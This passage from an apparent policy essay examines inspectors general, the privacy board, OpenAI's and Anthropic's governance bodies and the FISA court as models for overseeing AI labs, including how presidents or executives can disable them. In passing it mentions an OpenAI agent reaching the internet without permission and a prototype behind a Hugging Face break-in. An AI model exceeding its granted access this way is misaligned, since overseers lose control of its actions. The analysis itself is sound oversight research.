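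The CIA suspended the methods soon after the review, but interrogations resumed after the Justice Department gave new legal approval. The leaders of the intelligence committees received Helgerson's report in 2004, other members received it in 2006, and the public got a substantial version only in 2009. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, ordered an inquiry into the inspector general's own office. Helgerson had excellent information, but he had no power to make the agency stop or to publish what he knew.

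In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, published his review of the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump adviser. His staff found 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications, all of which the surveillance court had approved. An FBI lawyer had altered an email about Page's past relationship with another agency and later pleaded guilty. But Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the FBI to open its investigation of Trump's campaign. Each party could therefore use only part of the report to support its position.

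Horowitz then checked whether the Page case was exceptional. His auditors sampled 29 other surveillance applications and compared them with the files in which FBI agents must keep evidence for each factual claim. Four of the files were missing at first, and the auditors found apparent errors or unsupported claims in all 25 applications they could check. In their final report in 2021, they counted more than 400 failures to follow this procedure. The Justice Department thought only a handful of the errors would matter to the court. The sample suggested that careless paperwork was common in the FBI's applications. Democrats and Republicans in Congress had little reason to look for this problem while they were arguing about Page.

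Courts rarely uncover national security abuses. Strict rules on who may sue, claims of state secrecy and judges' deference to the government often block such cases, as *Inspectors General and National Security Oversight* (Sinnar, 2012) pointed out. Sinnar's longer 2013 study, *Protecting Rights from Within*, examined whether inspectors general could fill the gap. Its cases included the detention of hundreds of immigrants after the September 2001 attacks, the FBI's use of secret letters to demand phone and financial records, the CIA's interrogations, and the removal of Maher Arar, a Canadian whom American officials sent to Syria, where he was tortured.

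Inspectors general did best at establishing facts. They revealed a great deal about secret practices and identified violations that no court had reviewed. They did much less for the victims and seldom held senior officials to account. They often persuaded agencies to tighten their procedures, but rarely to accept firm limits on what the agencies could do. Sinnar therefore considers inspectors general a useful addition to courts and Congress but a poor substitute.

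Her findings are fairly encouraging for anyone who mainly wants to know what an AI lab is doing, but less so for anyone worried about a faction at the top, because inspectors general found senior officials the hardest to hold responsible.

### The dismissals of January 2025

Inspectors general have only weak legal protection against removal. The president must tell Congress 30 days before removing one and, since a 2022 reform, give a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", but does not have to show that the inspector general did anything wrong.

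On 24 January 2025, the fifth day of his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including all but two of the inspectors general in cabinet departments, without giving the notice and reasons the law required. Each received the same two-sentence email, which cited "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*. Senators asked Trump for both the notice and the reasons, but had received no answer by September, CBS News reported.

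Eight of those dismissed sued in February. On 24 September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them, Government Executive (2025) reported. Her reasoning shows how little the notice requirement protects inspectors general. If she reinstated them, Trump could send Congress the required notice and lawfully remove them 30 days later, so they had lost only a month in their posts. She did not think this was irreparable harm that justified reinstatement.

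Reyes postponed a decision on any other remedies, such as back pay, until the Supreme Court had ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to remove members of independent agencies. Trump won that case in 2026. In July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Storch v. Hegseth*, Reyes told both sides to prepare for the next round of motions. The inspectors general had been out of office for eighteen months by then, and the court had not awarded them anything.

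### After the dismissals

By spring 2026 Trump had removed about 20 inspectors general, and the Senate had confirmed eight of his replacements, according to *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, an essay in the newsletter Executive Functions. The eight include the inspectors general for the CIA, the intelligence community and the Defense Department, and most have ties to the administration. T. March Bell, the health department's inspector general, described the job as investigating "to support the initiatives of President Trump". At the Defense Department, Platte Moring froze a staff proposal to examine military strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. He wanted to consult the department's leaders first and worried that the review might become political.

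The administration also restricted hiring and funding. The Justice Department's inspector general's office declined to investigate allegedly political firings at the FBI, partly because of "limited resources". *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) describes cancelled reports and deleted web pages across the government. The Project On Government Oversight opposes a bill that would abolish the council through which inspectors general coordinate their work (*Congress Should Reject Newest Attempt To Defang Watchdogs*, 2026). Former leaders of that council have proposed their own reforms to protect its independence (Newhouse, *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis*, 2026).

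Some inspectors general have still investigated the heads of their departments. Joseph Cuffari, whom Trump appointed to the Department of Homeland Security in his first term, investigated an advertising campaign by its secretary, Kristi Noem. In March 2026 he told Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office. Public Citizen notes that the department had withdrawn or refused access to at least eight databases. The department's general counsel urged Cuffari not to communicate with Congress about the matter, but he did, and Trump later dismissed Noem. The Labor Department's new inspector general, a former Republican congressman, pursued allegations of travel fraud and other misconduct against the labor secretary. At the Defense Department, before Moring arrived, a career official named Steven Stebbins completed a highly critical report on Secretary Pete Hegseth's use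 of the messaging app Signal. The leaders of both parties on the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for the report.

Executive Functions suggests that Cuffari may have succeeded because the White House wanted Noem gone, and calls the Labor case puzzling. Stebbins's case is more useful for designing an overseer, because a request from both parties in Congress made him harder to silence.

The 2022 reform has done more to limit Trump's choice of temporary replacements than to prevent dismissals. When an inspector general leaves, the deputy normally takes over. The president may instead choose only an existing inspector general or a senior employee of an inspector general's office who had worked there for more than 90 days before the vacancy. Trump has told Congress in letters that it cannot limit his power to remove officials, yet he appears to have followed the rules on replacements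 each time. Most of the Senate-confirmed posts were still vacant in spring 2026, with career staff in charge, and Executive Functions argues that this is better than filling them with loyalists.

That argument is persuasive, though keeping an acting inspector general with a shrinking budget is only a modest success. Anyone designing an overseer for AI labs should decide in advance who takes over if the overseer is fired, because a president has less to gain from the firing if the replacement comes from the same staff.

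### What an inspector general could see of AI

An inspector general oversees an agency's own programmes, employees and spending. CAISI, the government centre that tests AI models, belongs to the Commerce Department, so that department's inspector general can audit it. Auditors could find out which models the centre tested, what the labs told it, and whether anyone in the department altered or suppressed a result. Their knowledge of a lab's unreleased system would be limited to what CAISI knew and what they could obtain with a subpoena connected to CAISI's work.

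The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General already has some experience with AI. In its *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (2025), acting inspector general Duane Townsend reported that the patent office had no measurable objectives for judging whether its AI tools worked and no plan for managing risks specific to AI. These are sensible things to check, but checking them is very different from finding out whether a lab's model has hidden abilities.

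Other inspectors general could examine how the military and the intelligence agencies use models they buy from labs. None has a mandate to inspect how a private lab uses its own models for its own purposes, so a lab's leaders could misuse a model in their own research for a year without giving an inspector general grounds to investigate.

Lab employees generally cannot use the urgent-concern route either, because it is open only to people who work or have worked for an intelligence agency, including as contractors. In one of the seven recent complaints, someone accused a defence contractor of selling products based on secret intelligence. The inspector general's office could not treat the complaint as an urgent concern because the complainant's employer did not qualify, so it had to refer it elsewhere. The OpenAI staff who noticed in May 2026 that an agent was reaching the internet without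 permission would have been ineligible for the same reason.

### Inspectors general under the five tests

Inspectors general have almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the Gang of Eight. An inspector general has professional investigators who can read original records and interview junior staff, but a president can choose the inspector general and, in practice, dismiss one at any time. Inspectors general do well on the last test because the law lets them report directly to Congress and they can publish anything that isn't secret. Their funding is a weakness because even an inspector general with a secure post needs staff, and the administration has shown that it can withhold them.

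Having dozens of inspectors general provides some redundancy against capture by an agency head, as Noem's experience showed. They are closer to a single overseer against the president, who removed 17 of them in a day.

A lab could have its own inspector, with access to its logs, models and staff. An inspector whom the chief executive could dismiss would be good at catching a reckless research team but nearly useless against the chief executive. Letting the president dismiss the inspector instead would protect the inspector from the company but not from the White House. Requiring both parties' leaders in Congress to agree to any dismissal would be safer, if the courts allowed it.

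## Independent boards

A board looks harder for a president to remove than an inspector general, because its members can come from different parties and their terms can end in different years. But most boards need a minimum number of members, called a quorum, before they can act, so leaving enough seats empty can disable them.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a public board that reviews secret counterterrorism programmes for the president, Congress and the public, but can only advise. OpenAI's board and the directors whom Anthropic's trust helps to choose are corporate overseers. They watch the managers of their own companies and can dismiss the chief executive, a power that congressional committees and inspectors general lack.

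### The privacy board

In 2004, Congress set up the privacy board inside the White House. Board member Lanny Davis resigned in 2007 after White House staff heavily edited the board's first report to Congress. Later that year, Congress made the board an independent agency.

The five members serve staggered six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The president must consult the other party's leaders before choosing members from that party. Members and their staff can read agencies' classified records and interview officials. If they need documents from a private company, they have to ask the attorney general to issue a subpoena. They cannot stop a programme, punish anyone or declassify a document.

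The board's best-known work is its review of a National Security Agency (NSA) programme that collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records included the numbers and times of calls but not what people said. The surveillance court had approved the collection since 2006, and Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed it in June 2013. The board published its review in January 2014, and its members split three to two on whether the programme was legal.

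The law, section 215 of the Patriot Act, let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The three Democrats objected that the NSA was receiving the records instead of the FBI, and that almost none of the records were connected to a particular investigation when the phone companies handed them over. The two Republicans thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable and noted that judges had repeatedly accepted it. They wanted to keep the programme, with stricter privacy rules.

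The board also checked whether the programme worked. Officials had credited the NSA's surveillance with helping in more than fifty terrorism cases. After reading the classified files, the majority found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the investigation. In one case the records had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, but he was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. The dissenters thought this was too narrow a test of an intelligence tool. But until the board's review, the public had heard only the agencies' account of their successes. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

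In July 2014 the board reviewed section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. Messages from Americans who write to those foreigners end up in the same databases. This time the members agreed that the core of the programme was legal and valuable, though they recommended tighter rules. The board returned to section 702 in September 2023 and split by party again. All five members wanted Congress to renew the law, but the three Democrats also wanted a judge's approval before officials could read what a search for an American had found. The two Republicans, including Beth Williams, objected.

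The three reports are good evidence that a board with no power to give orders can still be useful if it can read the files and publish its disagreements. But the board reviewed the collection of phone records only after Snowden had exposed it, more than seven years into the court-approved programme, and for much of that time the board had no members.

### Empty seats

The terms of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's first members ended in early 2008, and the Senate confirmed no replacements until 2012. The ACLU complained at the time that President Obama had failed to nominate people, and thought letters from members of Congress and civil liberties groups might finally have prompted him to act. The Senate then took almost a year and a half to confirm David Medine as chair, voting 53 to 45, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Confirms Chair of Privacy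 & Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Medine took office shortly before the Snowden leak.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) lost its quorum of three in January 2017 and regained it in October 2018, when the Senate confirmed three members on one day. *Senate confirms PCLOB members ahead of Privacy Shield second-annual review* (Dissent, 2018) reposts a trade report noting that the confirmations came shortly before European officials were due to review Privacy Shield, an agreement that let companies send Europeans' data to the United States. Those officials cared whether anyone was supervising American surveillance. Foreign pressure may therefore have done more to fill the seats than the board's own statute, which sets no deadline for nominations. The board lost its quorum again in 2021.

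Both parties had neglected the board, but in January 2025 President Trump deliberately disabled it. One seat was already vacant, and the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, was about to leave. That would have left three members: Williams and two Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. Dismissing either Democrat would then have ended the quorum. On 21 January the White House told the Democrats to resign within two days or lose their posts. LeBlanc and Felten refused, and Trump dismissed them.

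The Record reported that without a quorum the board could not open or close projects, though staff could continue work that members had already approved. The staff relied on a policy that the full board had adopted in October 2024 for this situation. In April 2026 they published a new report on section 702, shortly before Congress had to decide whether to renew it. Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that earlier boards had mostly worried about misuse of FBI searches for Americans' information, whereas the 2026 report warned that too few searches could cause the FBI to miss threats. The number of searches had fallen from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, before rising to 7,413 in 2025.

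Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) "a BethCLOB report", after Beth Williams, the board's one remaining member. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argued that the findings made a strong case for renewal. Congress nevertheless let section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, although surveillance under existing court approvals can continue until those approvals expire.

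The staff can still criticize an agency. A report they published in autumn 2026, announced on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page, found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and did little to direct its resources. The 2026 conclusions about section 702 may also be correct, but nobody was left to dissent from them, so readers had no opposing argument to compare them with, unlike in 2023, when Williams dissented from the majority.

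### What remains of removal protection

LeBlanc and Felten sued in February 2025. They first had to show that Congress had given them removal protection, a legal limit on when and how a president may dismiss an official. The statute has no removal-protection clause. According to MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025), they argued that Congress had protected them by giving members fixed, staggered terms and deleting a line about serving at the president's "pleasure".

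Judge Reggie Walton agreed on 21 May 2025 and ordered the government to reinstate LeBlanc and Felten. On 1 July three appeals judges suspended his order. Their ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), required "very clear and explicit language" before a court could limit the president's power. Courts have occasionally inferred protection from removal for officials who judge cases, but the privacy board only analyses and advises. LeBlanc and Felten warned that their removal would leave the board unable to do its job. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had heard similar arguments about other agencies and still sided with the government.

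In October 2025 the appeals court paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). On 29 June 2026 the justices ruled, by six votes to three, that Congress could not limit the president's power to dismiss FTC commissioners. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision allowing such limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to one president, so anyone who uses part of that power must answer to the president, who must be able to remove them. An agency uses executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases or sues people on the government's behalf.

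Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, noted that the Constitution has no provision on removal and that the founding generation disagreed about it. She also asked why the Federal Reserve should be an exception. The Court had upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, because of its "distinct historical tradition". Congress could hardly claim such a tradition for an AI board it created in 2027.

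*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) sided with the dismissed members in mid-November 2026, when LeBlanc's appeal was apparently still undecided. Winning the appeal may no longer be enough to revive the board. Felten could not have served past 29 January 2026, which passed while the case was on hold. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but he and Williams would make only two members, one short of a quorum.

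Under these decisions, Congress probably cannot protect the members of a board that gives orders to companies. It might still be able to protect the members of a board that only investigates and advises, but it would have to state the protection explicitly in the statute, and the justices have not said whether they would accept it. A board that could force AI labs to open their records would be using government power against private companies, so it would resemble the FTC more than the privacy board. Powers that made the board more useful would therefore also make it easier for a president to control.

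One way around this is to put the overseer in the legislative branch. The president cannot dismiss the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office and serves a fifteen-year term. But in 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so a congressional AI auditor could inspect and report but probably could not order a lab to stop anything.

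The Congressional Research Service suggests two other safeguards that *Slaughter* leaves available. Congress could require a quorum before an agency acts, which would let the Senate block the agency by refusing to confirm members. Congress could also require a supermajority, so that an agency would need at least one vote from the minority party. Both rules can stop an agency from acting. That makes sense for an agency that might abuse its power over citizens, but it works badly for a watchdog, because the people it watches would go unchecked.

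The limit of three members from one party is also weaker than it looks. It prevents a president from appointing a fourth Republican but does not require any Democrats, and three Republicans are a quorum. This is already happening at other agencies. FedManager's *Senate Confirms Key Positions at MSPB, OSC, FLRA, and Other Agencies* reported in August 2026 that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, has two Republicans and an empty third seat after Trump dismissed its Democratic member. *USPS nominations test the future of bipartisan boards* (Heckman and Wagner, 2026) reported that, by July, Trump had nominated only Republicans to the board of the Postal Service.

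### OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

A company's directors do not depend on the president for their posts, and they can dismiss the managers they oversee. OpenAI's directors were also unusually independent of investors. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and when it set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, the non-profit's board kept control. The directors' legal duty was to ensure that advanced AI benefited humanity, even at the investors' expense.

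Vacancies were also a factor at OpenAI. Its board had nine members at the start of 2023, but three left that year and were not replaced. On 17 November, four of the remaining six dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but giving the public no examples.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

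The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last, because the people and the money the company needed could leave with him. An overseer in that position has to convince employees as well as win a vote, and the directors had given employees very little evidence for their decision. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired, concluded in 2024 that trust between Altman and the board had broken down and that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings.

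The directors' knowledge of the company's unreleased systems is at least as relevant to oversight. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from Twitter. In 2025, Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that Altman had told directors a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the joint board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. By Hagey's account, nobody mentioned the test at a six-hour board meeting, and the independent directors learned of it when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway afterward.

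Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and another of the four, testified in 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, and that much of its evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The directors therefore learned the most from insiders who chose to bypass the chief executive. Oversight that depends on such insiders will fail when they are loyal to him, frightened or busy.

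### The safety committee and the attorneys general

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Company leaders brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and it can delay a release.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Because state attorneys general supervise charities, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose the change. They agreed on several conditions:

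- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The safety committee belongs to the foundation. It oversees how the company develops and releases models and can require precautions, including a halt to a release.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings and receive everything its directors receive.
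- Within a year, the foundation had to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who were not also directors of the company.
- The company must tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

These are improvements on 2023. The chair now has a right to the directors' papers, and voters in two states elect the officials who can enforce the terms, so neither Altman nor the president can dismiss those officials. But the minimum of two directors who don't sit on both boards is low, because if most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, they are supervising themselves.

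The committee's information still comes mainly from the company. The committee's clearest power is over releases, but a review before launch would not have caught the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, because that prototype was never intended for release. The committee could ask about internal tests, since its remit includes development, but it would need to know which tests to ask about.

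Outsiders also have trouble judging how well the committee works. Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that he could not disclose whether the committee had ever halted or delayed a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which is also a public benefit corporation, announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. The trust holds a special class of stock that pays nothing but lets its trustees elect some of Anthropic's directors, rising in stages to a majority. The trustees own no stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting Anthropic. The directors they have elected include Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

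The trust cannot block a training run or a release. It influences the company slowly, by choosing directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. This may be an advantage, because trustees can replace one director at a time, whereas OpenAI's directors had to choose between doing very little and starting a crisis. But the trust would be of little help if a chief executive were already misusing an unreleased system.

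A large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, but did not publish the required percentages in its announcement. The provision matters because the trust is supposed to resist financial pressure, and the people with the strongest financial interest can change its powers.

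Anthropic's planned share offering makes this more pressing. New investors might want fewer limits on profit, and a trust that chooses most of the board also prevents them from taking control. But small shareholders seldom organize, so scattered owners could find it harder to gather the votes to weaken the trust. The effect depends on which shares carry votes and how many of them the founders and early investors keep. A company that lists its shares in the United States must file its charter publicly, so anyone could at least read the exact terms.

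Trustees hear about unreleased systems from the company. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and another senior employee decided whether a more dangerous model had adequate safeguards. They had to share their decision and the underlying reports with the directors and the trust before going ahead. The trustees got the documents early enough to object. But managers wrote or commissioned those documents, and the directors could change the policy after consulting the trust.

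### How each board could be captured or disabled

| Test | Privacy board | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | The president, with the Senate's consent | The foundation's directors | The existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic |
| Who can remove it? | The president, as the law stood in late 2026 | The foundation's directors | Stockholders can rewrite its powers by a large majority |
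| Where does its information come from? | Agencies' files and staff | Mostly the company's managers | Anthropic's managers |
| Who pays for it? | Congress | The foundation, whose wealth is mostly OpenAI stock | The trustees have no stake in Anthropic |
| Whom can it tell? | The president, Congress and, for unclassified findings, the public | The foundation's and company's directors | Mainly the directors it elects |
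| How could it lose its members? | The president dismisses them or nominates nobody | Directors leave and the others do not replace them | Trustees leave and the others do not replace them |

The corporate boards would resist a president better than the privacy board would, because a president neither appoints nor removes their members. They are less able to resist their own company, which supplies their information and, in the foundation's case, most of the foundation's wealth. A president and a chief executive working together could get around both kinds of board, since the public board would be empty and the corporate board would know only what managers had told it.

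A corporate oversight body can lose members without any hostile act. Two of Anthropic's first five trustees had left by April 2024, one to work for the government, and more than a year passed before a new trustee joined. The remaining three could still choose directors. But people who know enough about AI to do this work have many other offers and conflicts of interest, so a small body will often be short of members.

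A rule for vacancies could reduce the harm by letting the remaining members of a public board keep the right to read files and publish individual findings. If Trump had dismissed only LeBlanc or only Felten, the other could then have gone on working. The rule could also suspend a lab's permission to use its riskiest systems internally whenever its overseer lacks a quorum, so that the lab would want the seats filled. But a president who wanted to punish the lab could then shut down its research by dismissing its overseers.

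## Courts that review secret activity

A federal judge can order an agency to stop an activity, which neither the privacy board nor an inspector general can do, and the president cannot dismiss the judge for it. One judge can also decide most matters alone, so a few vacancies do not disable a court as they disabled the board. But judges decide only matters that someone brings to them, and the party bringing secret matters has usually been the government, asking for permission.

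### How the surveillance court works

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has eleven members, all ordinary federal district judges, who take turns on duty in a secure courtroom in Washington. The Chief Justice alone chooses them. They serve for up to seven years and cannot serve a second term. They must come from at least seven of the country's judicial circuits, and at least three must live within 20 miles of the capital, according to the Congressional Research Service. No rule requires a balance of parties or professional backgrounds.

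A request to watch one person goes through these stages:

1. An agency, usually the FBI, sets out sworn facts to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, such as a spy or a member of a terrorist group. The attorney general or a senior deputy must approve the application.
2. Justice Department lawyers send the court a draft, normally at least a week before they want an order.
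3. A lawyer on the court's staff looks for gaps, questions the department and writes an analysis for the judge on duty.
4. The judge lets the department know whether the draft is acceptable, and may ask for more evidence, add conditions or hold a hearing. The department can revise the application or withdraw it.
5. The department files a final version, and the judge signs or refuses the order. An order to watch an American usually lasts 90 days.

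This proceeding is ex parte, meaning the judge hears only one side. Police get ordinary search warrants the same way, but people usually notice when the police search their homes, and can challenge the warrant if the case goes to trial. Most targets of foreign-intelligence surveillance never find out they were watched. If the judge refuses an order, the government can appeal to a three-judge court of review, whose members the Chief Justice also picks.

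Since 2015 the court has been able to call on outside advisers, known as amici, who have security clearances and expertise in privacy, intelligence or technology. A judge who faces a novel or significant legal question must appoint one, unless the judge finds it inappropriate. Amici mostly argue about the law. They do not reinvestigate the facts of a routine application, and they cannot appeal. In 2024 Congress gave party leaders and the senior members of its intelligence and judiciary committees the right to attend the court's hearings.

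### What the approval figures show

From 1979 to 2012 the court refused 11 of more than 33,900 applications, by the *Wall Street Journal*'s count. Critics called it a rubber stamp. Reggie Walton, the court's presiding judge in 2013, replied in letters to the Senate that the figures covered only final applications, not drafts that the government had changed or dropped after the court objected. His staff kept a tally for three months that summer and found that 24.4 per cent of applications had changed substantially during review. Walton also pointed out that judges in ordinary criminal cases had turned down only 5 of 13,593 wiretap requests between 2008 and 2012.

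Congress then required fuller statistics. Since 2015, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* has listed how many applications judges granted, modified or denied. An application that the government withdrew because the judge would not approve it now counts as a denial.

| Year | Applications | Granted without changes | Modified | Denied in part | Denied in full |
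|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,752 | 1,378 (79%) | 339 (19%) | 26 (1.5%) | 9 (0.5%) |
| 2017 | 1,614 | 1,147 (71%) | 391 (24%) | 50 (3%) | 26 (1.6%) |
| 2018 | 1,318 | 985 (75%) | 261 (20%) | 42 (3%) | 30 (2.3%) |

The court has since become much less busy, with orders to watch particular targets falling from 1,184 in 2018 to 337 in 2022, according to the intelligence agencies' own transparency reports. The executive also has some control over which statistics about the court are published. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts left two figures out of its 2018 report because the Justice Department said they were classified.

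A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence of deference. If government lawyers withdrew every draft that the court's staff criticized, a strict court would still appear to approve everything it received. But the modifications do not prove rigour, because some only shorten an order or add a reporting duty. The judges also have to trust the government's account of the facts, and four of them approved the faulty applications to watch Carter Page.

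A bigger flaw in using the statistics to measure oversight is that an application to watch one suspected spy counts the same as an application for the phone records of most of the country.

### Phone records and internet messages

In May 2006 the court first ordered phone companies to give the NSA daily records of practically all their customers' calls. The government had to renew the orders about every 90 days, and 15 judges had approved the programme a total of 36 times by January 2014. No judge wrote an opinion explaining why the law allowed it until Claire Eagan did in August 2013, after Snowden's leak. She reasoned that investigators could find a terrorist's unknown contacts only by searching the whole collection, so the whole collection was relevant to their work. The privacy board's majority later rejected this reading of the law.

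The judges did enforce some limits. In January 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had been checking incoming records against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 met the court's standard of suspicion. Walton wrote that the agency had violated the privacy rules so often that a critical part of them had "never functioned effectively". For several months he made the NSA get the court's approval for each number it wanted to search, but he let the collection continue.

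Ordinary courts disagreed about the programme once people could sue over it. In December 2013 one federal judge found it probably unconstitutional, and another upheld it eleven days later. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the Patriot Act did not authorize it. The surveillance court's view was therefore not absurd, but that court had heard no opposing argument for seven years.

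The court was much tougher in October 2011. Section 702 requires no warrant for each foreign target. Each year, the court instead reviews the government's general rules for choosing targets and handling Americans' messages. The NSA was collecting more than 250 million internet communications a year under this law, about 9 per cent of them directly from the cables and switches that carry internet traffic.

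In May 2011 the government told the court that it had misdescribed this smaller part of the collection. The NSA's equipment sometimes took in a whole bundle of messages, such as the contents of an inbox, when only one of them concerned a target. Judge John Bates had the agency examine a sample of about 50,000 items, and estimated that the NSA was acquiring up to 56,000 purely domestic messages a year. He ruled that the agency's handling of the bundles violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches.

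Bates gave the government 30 days to fix the problem or stop this part of the collection. He approved the NSA's tightened rules in November, and the agency later deleted much of what it had gathered. He complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme. His ruling shows that the court could act firmly when it learned of a problem, but it had approved the collection for years because the government had not disclosed this one.

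### FBI searches and the lapse of section 702

FBI agents may search section 702 data for an American's name if they expect to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. In October 2018 Judge James Boasberg found that agents had run large batches of searches without good reason, including one that used more than 70,000 identifiers linked to people with access to FBI buildings. Outside advisers argued against the government in the case, and Boasberg ruled the FBI's procedures unlawful. The court of review upheld part of his decision in 2019.

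The improper searches continued. In April 2022 Judge Rudolph Contreras described searches for 133 people arrested during the protests over George Floyd's murder, and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. He still approved the programme for another year, because the FBI had changed its search system and training. The court usually criticizes a programme, demands fixes and renews it, which has gradually improved the rules but gives agencies little reason to fear losing a programme.

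Only Congress could require a warrant for every search of this kind. In April 2024 an amendment to do so failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. Congress renewed section 702 for two years with tighter rules on FBI searches, and later extended it to June 2026.

Seven Republican senators joined Democrats to block another extension of the FISA surveillance program (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). On 11 June the House also failed to pass a short-term extension (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Democratic support had collapsed after President Trump picked Bill Pulte as temporary head of the intelligence agencies.

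The law lapsed on 12 June. In November Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, wanted to renew it before the new Congress met, while Senator Ron Wyden was holding out for major reforms. The court's existing yearly orders still let the agencies continue surveillance until 17 March 2027, nine months after the lapse. Anyone who relies on an expiry date to control a secret programme should therefore check when the permissions already granted run out.

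### The British double lock

Since the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, British intelligence agencies have needed two approvals for their most intrusive warrants. A minister must first decide that the surveillance is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must then review the minister's reasons and approve the warrant before it takes effect. In an urgent case the minister can act alone, but a commissioner must decide within three working days, and a refusal ends the warrant.

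The American procedure also involves a politician and a judge, since the attorney general must approve applications. The British system differs more in how it chooses its judges and what they can do afterwards. The prime minister appoints the commissioners, but only on the joint recommendation of the justice minister and the heads of the judiciary in England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland. Removing a commissioner requires a vote of both houses of Parliament, except in cases such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence. But their three-year terms are renewable, so a commissioner who hopes to stay has some reason to avoid annoying the government.

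The commissioners also have inspectors, who visit the agencies and examine how they have used their warrants. In 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, admitted serious problems in how it stored and deleted people's data. After an inspection, the head commissioner, Adrian Fulford, concluded that MI5's handling of the data had been "undoubtedly unlawful". MI5 had known of the problem for years while applying for warrants. The minister and the judge who make up the double lock had not caught it because they had both read the same incomplete applications.

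### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In early 2026, a dispute between the department and Anthropic over frontier AI went before ordinary courts, where both sides had lawyers.

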